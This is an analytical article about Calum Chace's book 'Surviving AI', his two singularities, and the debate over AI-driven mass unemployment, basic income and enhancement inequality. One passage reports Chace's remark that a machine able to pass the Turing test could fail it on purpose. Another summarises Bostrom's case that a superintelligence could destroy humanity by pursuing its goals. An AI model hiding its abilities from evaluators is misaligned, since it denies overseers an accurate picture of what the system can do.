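# Calum Chace's "Surviving AI" and the Two Singularities

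## The book, its author and its editions

*Surviving AI: The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2015 book by the British writer Calum Chace about what may happen to people when machines outperform them, first at paid work and later at every kind of thinking. Chace wrote it mainly for newcomers and assumes no technical knowledge. Most of the book is about superintelligence, an AI system much more intelligent than any person. In his summary of the book, Chace explains that he focuses on superintelligence because the human species could die out if it goes wrong.

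Chace came to AI from outside the field. According to London Futurists, the podcast he hosts with the futurist David Wood, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then spent thirty years in journalism and business, as a marketer, a strategy consultant and a chief executive. Danaylov (2016), in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*, says he retired in 2012 to concentrate on writing. He had already co-written a business book, *The Internet Start-Up Bible*, for Random House in 2000. He does not claim to be a scientist, and in *A Visit with Futurist Calum Chace* (2016), a blogger's interview, he says he is mainly interested in how AI affects society and individual people.

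Chace's first book on AI was *Pandora's Brain*, a techno-thriller about the first conscious machine. *Surviving AI* is its factual companion. The blogger dates the novel to 2014, but the author's note to *Two Singularities*, Chace's 2015 article introducing *Surviving AI*, dates it to earlier in 2015.

Chace told Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that he had been slightly obsessive about AI for some fifteen years, and that people's eyes glazed over when he raised it because they thought it was Hollywood nonsense. Interest grew after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine far cleverer than people could destroy them without malice, simply by pursuing goals that leave no room for them. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates took notice of the book and began to warn the public. By the time *Surviving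 AI* appeared, the argument had an audience, but much of that audience would never finish a book as long and difficult as Bostrom's.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Chace starts from the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He uses it again in his 2016 follow-up, *The Economic Singularity*. The definition covers only competence, so a machine can be highly intelligent by this measure without being conscious or kind. This lets Chace treat such a machine as a possible danger. One Goodreads reader objected that real intelligence includes altruism, but a definition that required good behaviour would assume from the start that intelligent machines are safe.

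Narrow AI is an AI system that does one kind of task. The writer Derek Sivers, in his notes on *Surviving AI*, records Chace's example of a machine that has to forget snakes and ladders to learn Ludo, a failing known as catastrophic forgetting. A person applies what they learned in one game to the next.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can carry out any cognitive task a person can. In the interview with Roell, Chace adds that an AGI has volition and may or may not be conscious. The volition is an extra assumption, since being able to do every task does not obviously involve wanting anything. The stage beyond AGI is superintelligence, which Chace does not call "artificial" because no natural superintelligence has ever existed to confuse it with.

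### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a variable becomes infinite. The standard example from physics is the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite and the known laws break down. Around the centre is a boundary called the event horizon. Nothing that crosses it can return, so nobody outside can learn what happens inside. Chace uses "singularity" to mean a point past which the normal rules stop applying, as at the centre, and the future cannot be foreseen, as behind the horizon. He tends to conflate the centre and the horizon when he explains the idea aloud. A physicist would distinguish them, because in general relativity the ordinary laws still hold at the horizon.

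On his blog, Chace credits the computing pioneer John von Neumann with first applying the word "singularity" to technology and human affairs, in the 1950s. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* traces the idea further back, to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny cause has an enormous effect. His examples include a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside, and a spark that sets a forest alight. Nobody can predict the outcomes in these examples. They are closer to what Chace means by a singularity, since neither they nor his two singularities involve a quantity that becomes infinite.

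By 2015 the word "singularity" had a poor reputation. Chace says that people had come to link it with a naïve faith that a superintelligent machine would magically solve every problem, and satirists called it "rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He thought Bostrom's book and the public warnings had changed this, because it was harder to mistake the singularity for a promise of paradise once serious people were saying that AGI might kill everyone. However, journalists reduced the warnings to predictions of doom and put a picture of the Terminator on almost every article. Chace still judged that the word could now serve a serious purpose, and he proposed a second use for it.

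Chace writes that within about three decades of 2015, automation may leave most people unable to earn a living and force society to create a new kind of economy. He calls this the economic singularity. Later, though quite likely still this century, the first AGI may become a superintelligence and change the world faster than people can follow, which is the technological singularity.

The word "singularity" fits the technological event better than the economic one. Nobody can say what a mind far above the human level would do, for much the same reason that, in Chace's comparison, an ant could not write a book about a person's inner life. His case for an economic singularity is only that it is very hard to see what should replace capitalism and liberal democracy, or how to make the change without turmoil. This is a lot of uncertainty, but of an ordinary kind. The shared name does put the two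 events in order and encourages the reader to prepare for both.

### What the book contains

The first edition has nine chapters in four parts, which a reviewer using the name Book Shark listed on Goodreads in January 2016. In the introduction, Chace presents the smartphone as the way most people already encounter AI. He says nobody had predicted this thirty years earlier, though it looks obvious in hindsight.

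Part one covers narrow AI, with definitions, a brief history of the research and a survey of the systems in use in 2015, including Apple's assistant Siri and the software that supermarkets use to forecast demand and hospitals use to allocate beds. Chace then imagines the near future by following a woman named Julia through a day. Her digital assistant wakes her at the best point in her sleep cycle and coaches her body language during a meeting, and a drone leaves groceries in the boot of her parked car. Chace also introduces the economic singularity in this part, as the time when machines can do a majority of jobs better or more cheaply than people.

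In part two Chace asks whether anyone can build an AGI, and when. He answers "probably" to the first question, provided humanity survives long enough. He argues that evolution, a slow and inefficient process, made human brains, which produce minds out of matter, so deliberate engineering should in principle be able to do the same. He considers three objections: John Searle's Chinese room, the claim that consciousness depends on quantum effects that no machine could reproduce, and the claim that people have souls. One possible route is to copy a brain, which would require good enough scanning, computing capacity and modelling. He reports that experts' estimates of how long AGI will take range from less than a decade to centuries.

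Part three covers superintelligence. Chace expects it to follow AGI quickly, because a machine at the human level can gain speed and capacity and then design better machines. In a passage recorded in Sivers's notes, Chace calculates that an emulated brain might run two million times faster than a living one, because signals travel at about 100 metres per second along neurons and about 200 million inside computers. That figure compares only signal speeds, and the real gain would depend on how much computation each step of thought requires. Sivers's notes also include one complication, that the chemical jump between neurons is much slower than the electrical signal. Chace then asks whether there would be one superintelligence or many, and sets out the optimistic and pessimistic cases.

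Part four is about Friendly AI, the project of making sure that a superintelligence has goals that are good for people. Chace rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, partly because a robot that had to work out every future consequence of its actions for people would never finish calculating and so would never move. He also thinks a ban on AI research would fail. Yet he suggests a possible fallback of waiting ten or twenty years for a "Sputnik moment" that shows AGI is close, then imposing a ban if safety work has lagged. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the shock makes a ban feasible. The plan also depends on an early warning, but Chace himself remarks elsewhere in the book that a machine clever enough to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, would be clever enough to fail it on purpose.

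### Editions and companion books

Booksellers, including Schweitzer, date the first edition to 29 July 2015 and name Three Cs as the publisher. Chace's Goodreads biography gives the date as September. The book probably went on sale in July and was launched in September, since Chace's list of his media appearances includes fifteen BBC interviews in the second week of September, during the BBC's Machine Intelligence Week.

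The book has grown considerably since 2015. The 2015 text on Bookshare, an accessible library, has 186 pages, while the paperback that booksellers now sell has just over 300, though still dated 2015. Joe Hempel read the earlier audiobook, which a listener in 2015 timed at just over four hours. Chace reads the version now on Audible, which lasts six hours and 49 minutes.

How to Learn Machine Learning's *Review of Surviving AI by Calum Chace* lists a second publication in 2018 but does not describe any changes. For the third edition, Chace says, he spent much of 2020 updating *Surviving AI* and *The Economic Singularity* together. The two books now share their first two parts, "AI Today" and "AI Tomorrow", which contain most of the new material in *Surviving AI*.

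Chace published *The Economic Singularity*, a book about the first of his two singularities, in July 2016. In an article of the same name, Chace (2016) states that most people will be unemployable within a few decades. The bookshop Readings still lists the book's original subtitle, "Artificial intelligence and the death of capitalism". Chace reworked the last part so heavily for the third edition, in 2020, that he changed the subtitle to "Artificial Intelligence, and Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism". Fully automated luxury capitalism is his name for a market economy in which machines make goods so cheap that people live well without jobs.

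The academic press Chapman & Hall/CRC published the 376-page *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* in 2018, in its series on AI and robotics. An endorser on Routledge's page for the book says it merges the two earlier titles and adds a wealth of new material. *Stories from 2045*, a collection of short stories by members of the Economic Singularity Foundation, followed in 2019. Chace co-founded the foundation, a think tank on the future of jobs. He has also written a second thriller, *Pandora's Oracle*.

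### Reception

Chace's endorsements page reproduces the praise on the jacket of *Surviving AI* in full. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, calls the book "sober and easy-to-read". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recommends it to newcomers as even-handed, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, finds it "exceptionally clear, well-researched and balanced". The philosopher John Danaher says it fills the gap between academic writing like Bostrom's and the pronouncements of Musk, Gates and Hawking in the popular press. These are blurbs, and some come from people with a stake in the message: Tallinn helped to found the centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh ran, and another endorser, David Wood, is now Chace's co-host. They are decent evidence that specialists found no glaring errors in the book, but of little more. The most guarded blurb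 is for *The Economic Singularity*. Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford wrote that such books matter not because the future "will necessarily happen exactly in the way described", but because it is useful to be prepared.

The book has received little independent coverage. Chace records a favourable review on Monocle Radio on 1 October 2015. He also lists a *Guardian* article by Charles Arthur from that November, about technological unemployment (lasting job loss caused by machines) and whether it might split the human species. Sivers, who read the book in 2019, gave it 6 out of 10 and suggested it as a first book on AI for people who know nothing about the field. The blogger Callan, in *Surviving AI, by Calum Chase*, found it sober and clear, and liked its frankness about the uncertainty of nearly everything in the field. But Callan learned little from it and would send beginners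 to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a livelier book that covers much the same ground.

Ordinary readers have been kinder, with about two thirds of the roughly 600 people who rated the book on Goodreads giving it four or five stars, though the ratings combine different editions and several reviewers had free copies. One reader found the scenarios too binary and wanted a serious discussion of people merging with machines. Another noted the lack of an index and quoted the "Sputnik moment" passage to criticize its repeated use of "perhaps" and "might".

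Listeners on Audible called the book a summary of Bostrom and thought it leaned towards optimism, though a Goodreads reader thought it leaned towards pessimism. One Audible listener complained that Chace dismisses the Chinese room by saying that people disagree with Searle. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. If Chace's reply is as brief as the listener says, it is a poor defence of the claim that machines could be conscious. It weakens his warning about superintelligence much less, because a machine that plans and acts better than people is dangerous whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

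None of this is sustained criticism, and no specialist seems to have written any of *Surviving AI*. The economist Robin Hanson did criticize *The Economic Singularity* at length. In *On Economic Singularity*, he objects that Chace's main evidence for mass unemployment is a series of impressive demonstrations.

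## The economic singularity: will machines take most jobs?

Chace's definition of the economic singularity has shifted over the years, and the evidence he needs depends on which version he is predicting. *Surviving AI*, in a line that ADP's *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018) quotes, defines it as the moment when AI "renders most of us unemployed, and indeed unemployable". The 2016 book, in a passage that Hanson quotes, asks whether machines will leave "a large minority of people – perhaps a majority" without paid work, which is a milder outcome. In an interview with Mixed Migration Review (2019), he put the figure at half of us. In a Forbes article, Chace (2025) wrote of "the vast majority". His mid-2026 discussion paper sets the strictest test, requiring machines to be cheaper, better and faster than humans at every task a person might do for money.

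If a third of adults could not find work, unemployment would be worse than in the Great Depression, but most people would still live on wages. Society would need the new kind of economy Chace has in mind only if most people could not earn a living, so that is the claim to test.

The word "unemployable" can also mislead, since a person can always offer to work for less than a machine costs. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that if machines came to do every task well, wages would fall so far that most people could not live on them, though some might still work for other reasons.

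In ordinary technological unemployment, a typist might lose her job to a word processor, but the economy still has plenty of work for people, perhaps in another town or for someone with other skills. In a Gresham College lecture, the economist Daniel Susskind calls this frictional and contrasts it with structural technological unemployment, in which there is too little work left for people to do. Chace predicts structural unemployment for most of the population.

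Two other writers used the phrase "economic singularity" in 2015 for different things. The Yale economist William Nordhaus meant a point after which economic growth keeps accelerating because computers can replace labour. He looked for signs of it in the statistics and concluded that it was not near. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* takes a common threshold for such "explosive" growth, 30% a year, from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Runaway growth and mass unemployment could each happen without the other. Output might soar while people earned high wages in the few jobs that machines could not do, or people might lose their jobs to machines only slightly cheaper than they are, with little extra growth. The journalist Steven Hill used the phrase in writing about the gig economy, where companies such as Uber replace steady jobs with piecework.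 The people Hill worries about still have work, but it is insecure and badly paid.

Farming and industry also changed the rules of economic life, and Hanson's 2008 essay counts both as singularities. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold, and nobody living before either change could have described what came after. By this standard, Chace's economic singularity would be the latest of several, and it would qualify only if growth jumped again, which his definition does not require. The better reason for the dramatic name is that people would no longer supply most of the skilled labour, as they did through both earlier changes.

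### The case for it

Most economists would call Chace's prediction an example of the Luddite fallacy, their name for the belief that automation causes lasting unemployment. As the IMF (2025) notes in its magazine, two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. Automation makes goods cheaper, and people spend the savings on other things that somebody has to produce. Chace accepts that this is what happened in the past.

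Chace's 2016 book bases its case for a different future on three premises. Machines can in principle do the cognitive and manual tasks that make up our jobs. They are matching or overtaking people at taking in and passing on information in images and ordinary language. They are also improving exponentially, and though the pace may slow a little, it will stay very fast. Chace writes that anyone who accepts all three must admit that mass unemployment is at least possible. The premises support that modest conclusion, but they do not make mass unemployment likely, partly because they are about tasks rather than whole jobs. As *Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) points out, firms tend to automate some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest to a person. That person then produces more, and whether the firm needs fewer people depends on how much more its customers want to buy.

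Chace uses horses to show that new technology can put workers out of a job for good. By his figures, 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, the year of "peak horse", and about two million live there today. Horses could provide only muscle power, and engines provided it more cheaply. People moved into work that needed thinking, and Chace argues that they will have no other work to move into once machines think better too. The analogy shows that an economy can grow while it stops needing one kind of worker. But a horse could never learn a second trade, so the analogy does not establish that people are in the same position. That depends on whether machines will match the whole range of human skills.

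Economists who doubt this usually say that people will always bring creativity and empathy to a partnership with machines. In his 2016 article on the book, Chace replies that few people are exceptionally creative in their daily jobs, and that machines can also combine ideas in new ways. He cites a DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games and found a new way to win at Pong, though the well-known example is Breakout, where the program learned to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. He concedes that machines have no empathy, but thinks they fake it well enough for many purposes, and mentions Paro, a robotic baby seal that many patients adore. This argument is convincing where people want comfort, but less so where they want another person. Hanson accepts in his 2008 essay that rich people may keep paying for human service and entertainment, perhaps at rising wages. Such jobs seem unlikely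 to employ most of the population, however.

Chess players call a team of a person and a machine a centaur, and economists have borrowed the word for the partnership they expect at work. Chess is no longer a good example of such a partnership, because the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

The columnist Martin Wolf argues that the economy will create new jobs. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, a conversation with Krugman, he says that after every wave of machinery, people found new ways to spend their incomes and ended up in jobs that nobody had imagined. Chace answers this argument with American labour statistics, saying that 80% of today's official job categories existed in 1900 and that 90% of American workers do jobs that existed then.

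The economist David Autor and three colleagues reached an apparently opposite result by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. They found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. Both figures can be right. "Wind turbine technician" is a new title, but the job falls under mechanics in a broad classification, and mechanics already existed in 1900. Counting categories therefore misses new work of this kind, while counting titles overstates it whenever an old job splits into specialisms or gets a grander name.

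Job titles are the better guide to whether displaced workers find something else to do, because a turbine technician spends the day on tasks that nobody did in 1900. So the 90% figure is weak evidence against the economists. Chace gives a stronger reply in the 2025 article. Economists accuse people like him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work. He agrees that the amount isn't fixed and that growing demand will create new jobs, but he sees no reason why people rather than machines must fill them.

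### How fast the jobs would go

Hanson agrees that machines will eventually take almost all jobs, and in a 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib he expected "a big sudden effect" within a century. But he objects that Chace's three premises could have been true for centuries. It has long been possible in principle to automate human tasks, machines have been getting closer to doing so all along, and they have improved exponentially. This objection works well against the first and third premises but less well against the second, since no machine in 1900 was anywhere near handling ordinary language.

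In his blog post *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson explains why exponential improvement in computing need not cause a sudden surge in job losses. Suppose each job has a threshold, the computing power at which a machine can replace the person doing it. If the thresholds are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of power allows machines to take only a small share of jobs, so exponential progress produces slow, steady losses.

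How fast machines take jobs depends on how jobs are spread across levels of difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that machine ability doubles every 18 months and must double 40 times, about a trillionfold, to get from the easiest job to the hardest. If jobs are spread evenly across those doublings, machines take 2.5% of them with each doubling, or about 1.7% a year for 60 years. Labour markets cope with changes of that size. But if half of all jobs sit within five doublings of one another, machines take that half in seven and a half years once they reach it, even though they are improving no faster than before.

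For most people to lose their livelihoods within a few decades, Chace has to assume either something like this clump or much faster progress. If ability doubled every six months, even evenly spread jobs would all be gone in 20 years. Chace does claim in the 2025 article that progress is now faster than exponential, because better algorithms compound the gains from better chips.

Hanson draws his evidence for an even spread from history. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's similar book *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson (2015) observes that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate at which machines displaced workers held fairly steady. He saw no particular reason to expect a burst of job losses soon. He also dismissed the most famous number in the debate, an estimate by two Oxford researchers that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, because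 it came mainly from their subjective labelling of 70 occupations as automatable or not.

Hanson's own forecast was weaker than his criticism. He informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, which implied another two to four centuries. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites his survey as an example of extrapolating from past capabilities. Such a forecast fails if progress speeds up, as it did. According to *The twilight of the chatbots*, AI systems went in a few months from doing a couple of hours of work, with many errors, to doing sixteen hours or more from a single prompt.

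There is also some reason to expect a clump, which Hanson himself described in 2008. He pictured human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. Usually the water creeps up the shore, but if machines were close to human-level thought, it would have reached a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a vast number of jobs at once. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to do this. Language models look like a partial version of it, since one model can draft contracts, write software and answer customers, and improving the model helps with all of them. That makes a clump fairly plausible for office work, but the argument is much weaker for plumbing or nursing, which also need capable robots.

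### The bet on common sense

Chace and Hanson bet on part of this disagreement. *The Economic Singularity* repeats a May 2015 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines would have common sense within a decade. Hanson offered odds of 50 to 1 against, and Chace accepted. Hanson would pay $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay $100 if they didn't. The bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance above about 2%, so Chace could have been reasonable to accept it even if he lost.

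Hanson and Chace never defined exactly what would count as common sense for their bet. Hanson originally offered to bet against "full human level common sense". Chace's post announcing the bet is much looser. He writes that common sense may not allow a precise definition "but you know it when you see it", and describes it as a mental model of the world good enough to predict the results of an action. His example, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, is throwing a chair from a stage into an audience. Any person knows that people would put up their hands, and that there would be some damage and upset. Chace adds that common sense falls a long way short of AGI.

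The two men appointed David Wood of London Futurists as an impartial judge instead of negotiating a definition. Wood is now Chace's co-host and largely shares his view of the future of work. In his blog post *Disbelieve?* (2024), Wood too expects machines to do most new jobs better than people. Hanson might choose a different judge today, though none of this is a reason to think Wood would judge unfairly.

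Neither side appears to have published a settlement of the bet. The best available test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which came four months after the deadline and tried 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions were built from ones that at least one leading model had got wrong in May or June 2026. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. The exam is an imperfect guide to the bet because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and only 16 of the questions were about everyday physical common sense.

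Machines probably met Chace's description in time, since a language model of mid-2026 can easily explain what happens when a chair lands in an audience. They probably did not meet Hanson's wording, because an adult with full common sense answers easy questions more consistently than these models do. It is awkward for Chace to collect, because his discussion paper says that AI systems "do not understand the world around them" and gives their lack of common sense as the main reason they cannot yet take our jobs.

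### Jobs and driverless cars in 2026

Mass unemployment has not begun. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. That rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Hiring has also been weak. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the economy added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026 and lost 6,000 in November. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, even the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The share of adults in work was 59.3%, little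 changed since January.

Beginners in office jobs would probably feel the effects of AI first. In 2025 Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Newer figures from Stanford and ADP, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, show that employment in the age group as a whole has grown since late 2022, by 2.7% a year among men and 1.3% among women. AI was not the main cause of the gap between men and women. Total employment can grow while some occupations lose jobs, so the earlier finding may still stand, but jobs elsewhere have more than made up for any such losses.

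Chace expected self-driving vehicles to give the first clear warning. The description of his 2016 book calls them the probable "canary in the coal mine" that would alert everyone not yet paying attention. In his blog post "Don't panic!", Chace wrote that fully autonomous vehicles would go on sale in the coming decade, perhaps within five years. By 2018 a reader on Goodreads was complaining that these forecasts had failed.

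Self-driving cars did arrive, mainly as a taxi service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now gives hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in American cities. The public has not taken this as a sign that their own jobs are next. In 2026, Chace explained on the podcast Future Around & Find Out why self-driving cars "didn't wake us up". One likely reason is that the cars spread city by city over several years, so no large group of drivers lost their jobs at once.

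### Gradual change or an avalanche

Chace does not think healthy employment figures are evidence against his view. The venture capital firm a16z has called talk of a jobs apocalypse "unhelpful marketing, bad economics, and worse history". In the discussion paper, Chace replies to economists who make similar arguments. He says they assume the future will be like the past, and that there is no data because the transition has not started, just as there was no data about international air travel in 1908.

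In a 2025 article, Chace explains why the data might look fine until very late. As long as people can do some paid jobs that machines cannot, growing demand will create enough of those jobs for almost everyone, though people will have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines learn to do the last of these jobs, society will go from full employment to full unemployment in what Chace calls an avalanche.

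This makes his theory very hard to test in advance, though it predicts that people will change jobs more often. American figures don't show this yet. The number of people who had been out of work for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year to November 2026. This measure is crude because it misses the many people who move straight from one job to the next, but it should be rising if machines are pushing people out of jobs ever faster.

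The avalanche also depends on displaced workers being able to do the jobs that remain. If the last human jobs were in surgery and plumbing, most accountants and drivers could not switch to them, and a large minority of workers would be unemployed long before those last jobs were automated. That outcome, which would at least give governments some warning, is closer to what Chace wrote in 2016 and seems more likely.

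In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution and expects it to change jobs radically. But he argues that, like electricity, it will affect the economy only after firms have turned it into products and organizations have learned to use them. He allows that AI systems that improve themselves could break this pattern, but he is not very worried about it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) supports part of his case, arguing that even expensive benchmarks made of realistic work tasks are a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

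Chace's discussion paper imagines the kind of milestone that Narayanan rules out. In its scenario, several companies release agents in 2033 that have an adult's common sense and can do any task without supervision. Aggressive firms adopt them and dismiss most of their staff, and competitors have to follow or go bust. Within months, machines have replaced people in most jobs at most companies in the developed world.

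Chace has a point about competition, and an agent that can fill an existing role requires less reorganization than electricity did. Factories had to change their whole layout to get the most out of electric motors. But months would still be very fast for firms that must first learn to trust the agents. Chace thinks human inertia will hold automation back until the singularity arrives, which is why he finds 2040 more plausible than this decade. He does not explain why the inertia should then disappear. The horses in his comparison also disappeared gradually. The United States still had about three million in 1960, 45 years after the peak.

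## What would follow if most people could not earn a living

Chace thinks a society without jobs would need something like a UBI, a regular, unconditional payment from the state to every citizen, but that it would not be enough. In 2015 he expected even Americans, whose resistance to socialism he called visceral, to accept a UBI quickly once most of them were undeniably unemployable. He told Roell that harder problems would remain. People would have to find meaning without work, decide who gets the best houses, live with a small group that owned the machines, and get through the change without civilization breaking down.

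### UBI and its limits

In *What's wrong with UBI?*, Chace (2017) imagines a society where 40% of people cannot find paid work. He is fairly sure the other 60% would not let them starve, if only because so many angry and desperate people would be dangerous. He objects to the words "universal" and "basic" in "universal basic income".

Chace calls paying a basic income to people like Rupert Murdoch and Bill Gates a terrible waste. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the state can tax the money back. Suppose there are 100 people, 40 of them without work, and the payment is $20,000 a year. If only the 40 receive it, each of the 60 workers pays $13,333 in tax. If all 100 receive it, each worker pays $33,333 and gets $20,000 back, so everyone ends up with the same amount either way. In 2025 Chace made a better objection, that a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young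 person starting out. But most proposals would replace only some existing benefits, as Wood notes on his blog dw2, so she could keep the rest.

The more serious fault is that the income would be only basic. A low income is bearable between jobs, but these people would live on it for the rest of their lives. Chace told Marr (2021), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Kill Capitalism*, that if a basic income is all we can give people, "we've failed". In 2017 he proposed a "Progressive Comfortable Income", which would go only to those who need it and would be enough for a rich and satisfying life. He admitted he had not worked out how to pay for it.

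The economist John Kay, whom Chace cites, argues that any UBI introduced today would be either impossibly low or impossibly expensive. Wood quotes a *Guardian* writer's 2016 estimate that paying every American adult $2,000 a year would cost about $563 billion. At that rate, $20,000 each would cost $5.6 trillion, when total federal revenue was about $3.3 trillion a year. Most taxpayers would get some of this back through their own payments, but tax rates would still have to be very high, and Chace expects that many rich people would leave. Kay deliberately leaves out mass technological unemployment, so his argument does not show what a much richer, automated economy could afford.

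Basic-income trials don't settle it either. According to King's College London's *From innovation to inequality*, OpenResearch, a group with ties to OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave people in Texas and Illinois an unconditional $1,000 a month in a trial from 2020 to 2023. The recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group. Chace's 2016 book uses an older case, the Canadian town of Dauphin, where the government guaranteed families a minimum income in the 1970s. According to one Goodreads reader's summary, only teenagers and mothers of newborns stopped working altogether. Whether a UBI would make people idle hardly matters once there are no jobs to give up, though the results are reassuring on that point. The trials were also temporary and paid for by outsiders, so they cannot show whether a country could fund such payments permanently.

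Pilots in Indian villages are more relevant because they show how extra spending affects supply. The economist Guy Standing, whom Wood quotes, reports that local farmers planted more rice and wheat when their neighbours had more to spend, and food prices fell. Payments to the poor need not raise prices if producers can easily make more. That should hold for most things machines make, but not for land.

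### Meaning and the best houses

Chace has become less worried that people without jobs would lack meaning. In his 2025 Forbes article he cites a Gallup survey of 128,000 workers in which only 20% found a meaningful connection in their jobs. He also names three groups who live happily without paid work: aristocrats, comfortably-off retired people and children. The survey suggests that most people would not miss their jobs very much. The three groups are weaker evidence about how a healthy 30-year-old whom nobody will ever need to hire would fare, because aristocrats had high status, retired people have usually earned their leisure and children expect to be useful later.

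Chace asks Roell who would get the beachfront properties and the Aston Martins. Robots could build more cars but not more coastline. If people went on buying and selling houses, the best ones would go to whoever already had the most money, and nobody else could earn enough to buy one. A Goodreads reader took the 2016 book to predict this "hard stop of economic mobility", and Chace does not seem to have an answer to it.

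### The gods and the useless

Chace seems most worried that humanity could split in two. He borrows the names for the two halves, "the gods and the useless", from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the version he gave Roell, most people stop working and drop out of economic life, while the minority who own the AI systems come to own almost everything else. The owners also have privileged access to new ways of improving the body and mind, and soon become so much smarter and faster than everyone else that they are in effect another species. In his 2015 article, Chace adds that they would be under "immense temptation" to separate themselves from the rest.

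Chace argues at length only for the loss of jobs. Recent history gives some support to the idea that ownership would become concentrated, since the richest 1% received half of the growth in global wealth between 2000 and 2015, according to King's College London. But pension funds also own shares in technology companies, and governments could buy some too. Chace assumes that powerful enhancements will arrive at about the right time, that they will work on adults, and that the owners will keep them to themselves.

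The assumption that owners would keep enhancements to themselves is hard to reconcile with Chace's later view that automation will make nearly everything cheap. A drug or an implant might spread as smartphones did, from the rich to almost everyone within a couple of decades. But if an enhancement needed a lot of computing power, the gap between rich and poor would last, because the rich could always buy more computing power. Chace recommends a novel about this, Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, in which rich people upload their minds to fast computers while poorer people's minds run very slowly. A lot therefore depends on which kind of enhancement comes first.

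### Chace's scenarios for the new economy

The sixth chapter of the 2016 book summarizes its scenarios. Chace also explores the subject in essays, interviews and "Future Bites", a series of scenarios on his blog, though the outcomes there may not match the book's list exactly. He calls one of them an "un-forecast", meaning he is not predicting it.

In "Generous Google", a handful of technology companies produce most of the world's output and agree to fund a global UBI to prevent social collapse. Chace doubts that the economics would work. Competitors usually reduce exceptional profits, and regulators eventually investigate companies that avoid this by becoming monopolies.

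"The Star Trek Economy", which Wood quotes on dw2, is set in about 2050 and follows a woman named Lauren. In the story, governments' incomes and the cost of supporting their citizens fall together for a few years, and it is unclear which will fall faster. Then prices drop so far that car-rental companies often don't bother to collect payment. Property prices collapse and wipe out huge fortunes, but few people mind. In 2016 Chace called radical abundance the goal, but doubted that getting there would be "plain sailing".

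These two scenarios need opposite conditions. Companies can fund the world's income only if they keep very large profits, while prices fall to almost nothing only if competition eliminates those profits. Chace's later plan combines high taxes on owners with very low prices, so it requires profits somewhere between these extremes.

One of the Future Bites on Chace's website is titled "Populism paves the way for something worse". He told Marr that people will see robots driving, conclude that their own jobs are next, and panic, which will bring "very nasty populist politicians" to power. Because he spoke of this as something that will happen, it seems to be the outcome he is most confident about if nobody prepares. Driverless taxis have not caused such a panic so far, though a sudden wave of dismissals might.

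In 2025 Chace warned that, without a plan, a sudden loss of jobs could lead to mass starvation. That seems unlikely in rich countries. During the Covid pandemic, which Chace discusses on Future Around & Find Out as a lesson in distributing money, governments began paying much of the population within weeks. But they borrowed most of the money, and lenders expected the economy to recover.

### Would the economy shrink?

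In a passage Hanson quotes from the 2016 book, Chace writes that as people lose their jobs, falling demand will overtake the price cuts that automation allows, making economic contraction "pretty much inevitable". Hanson replies that an economy can do fine when average demand is high and growing, even if median demand falls.

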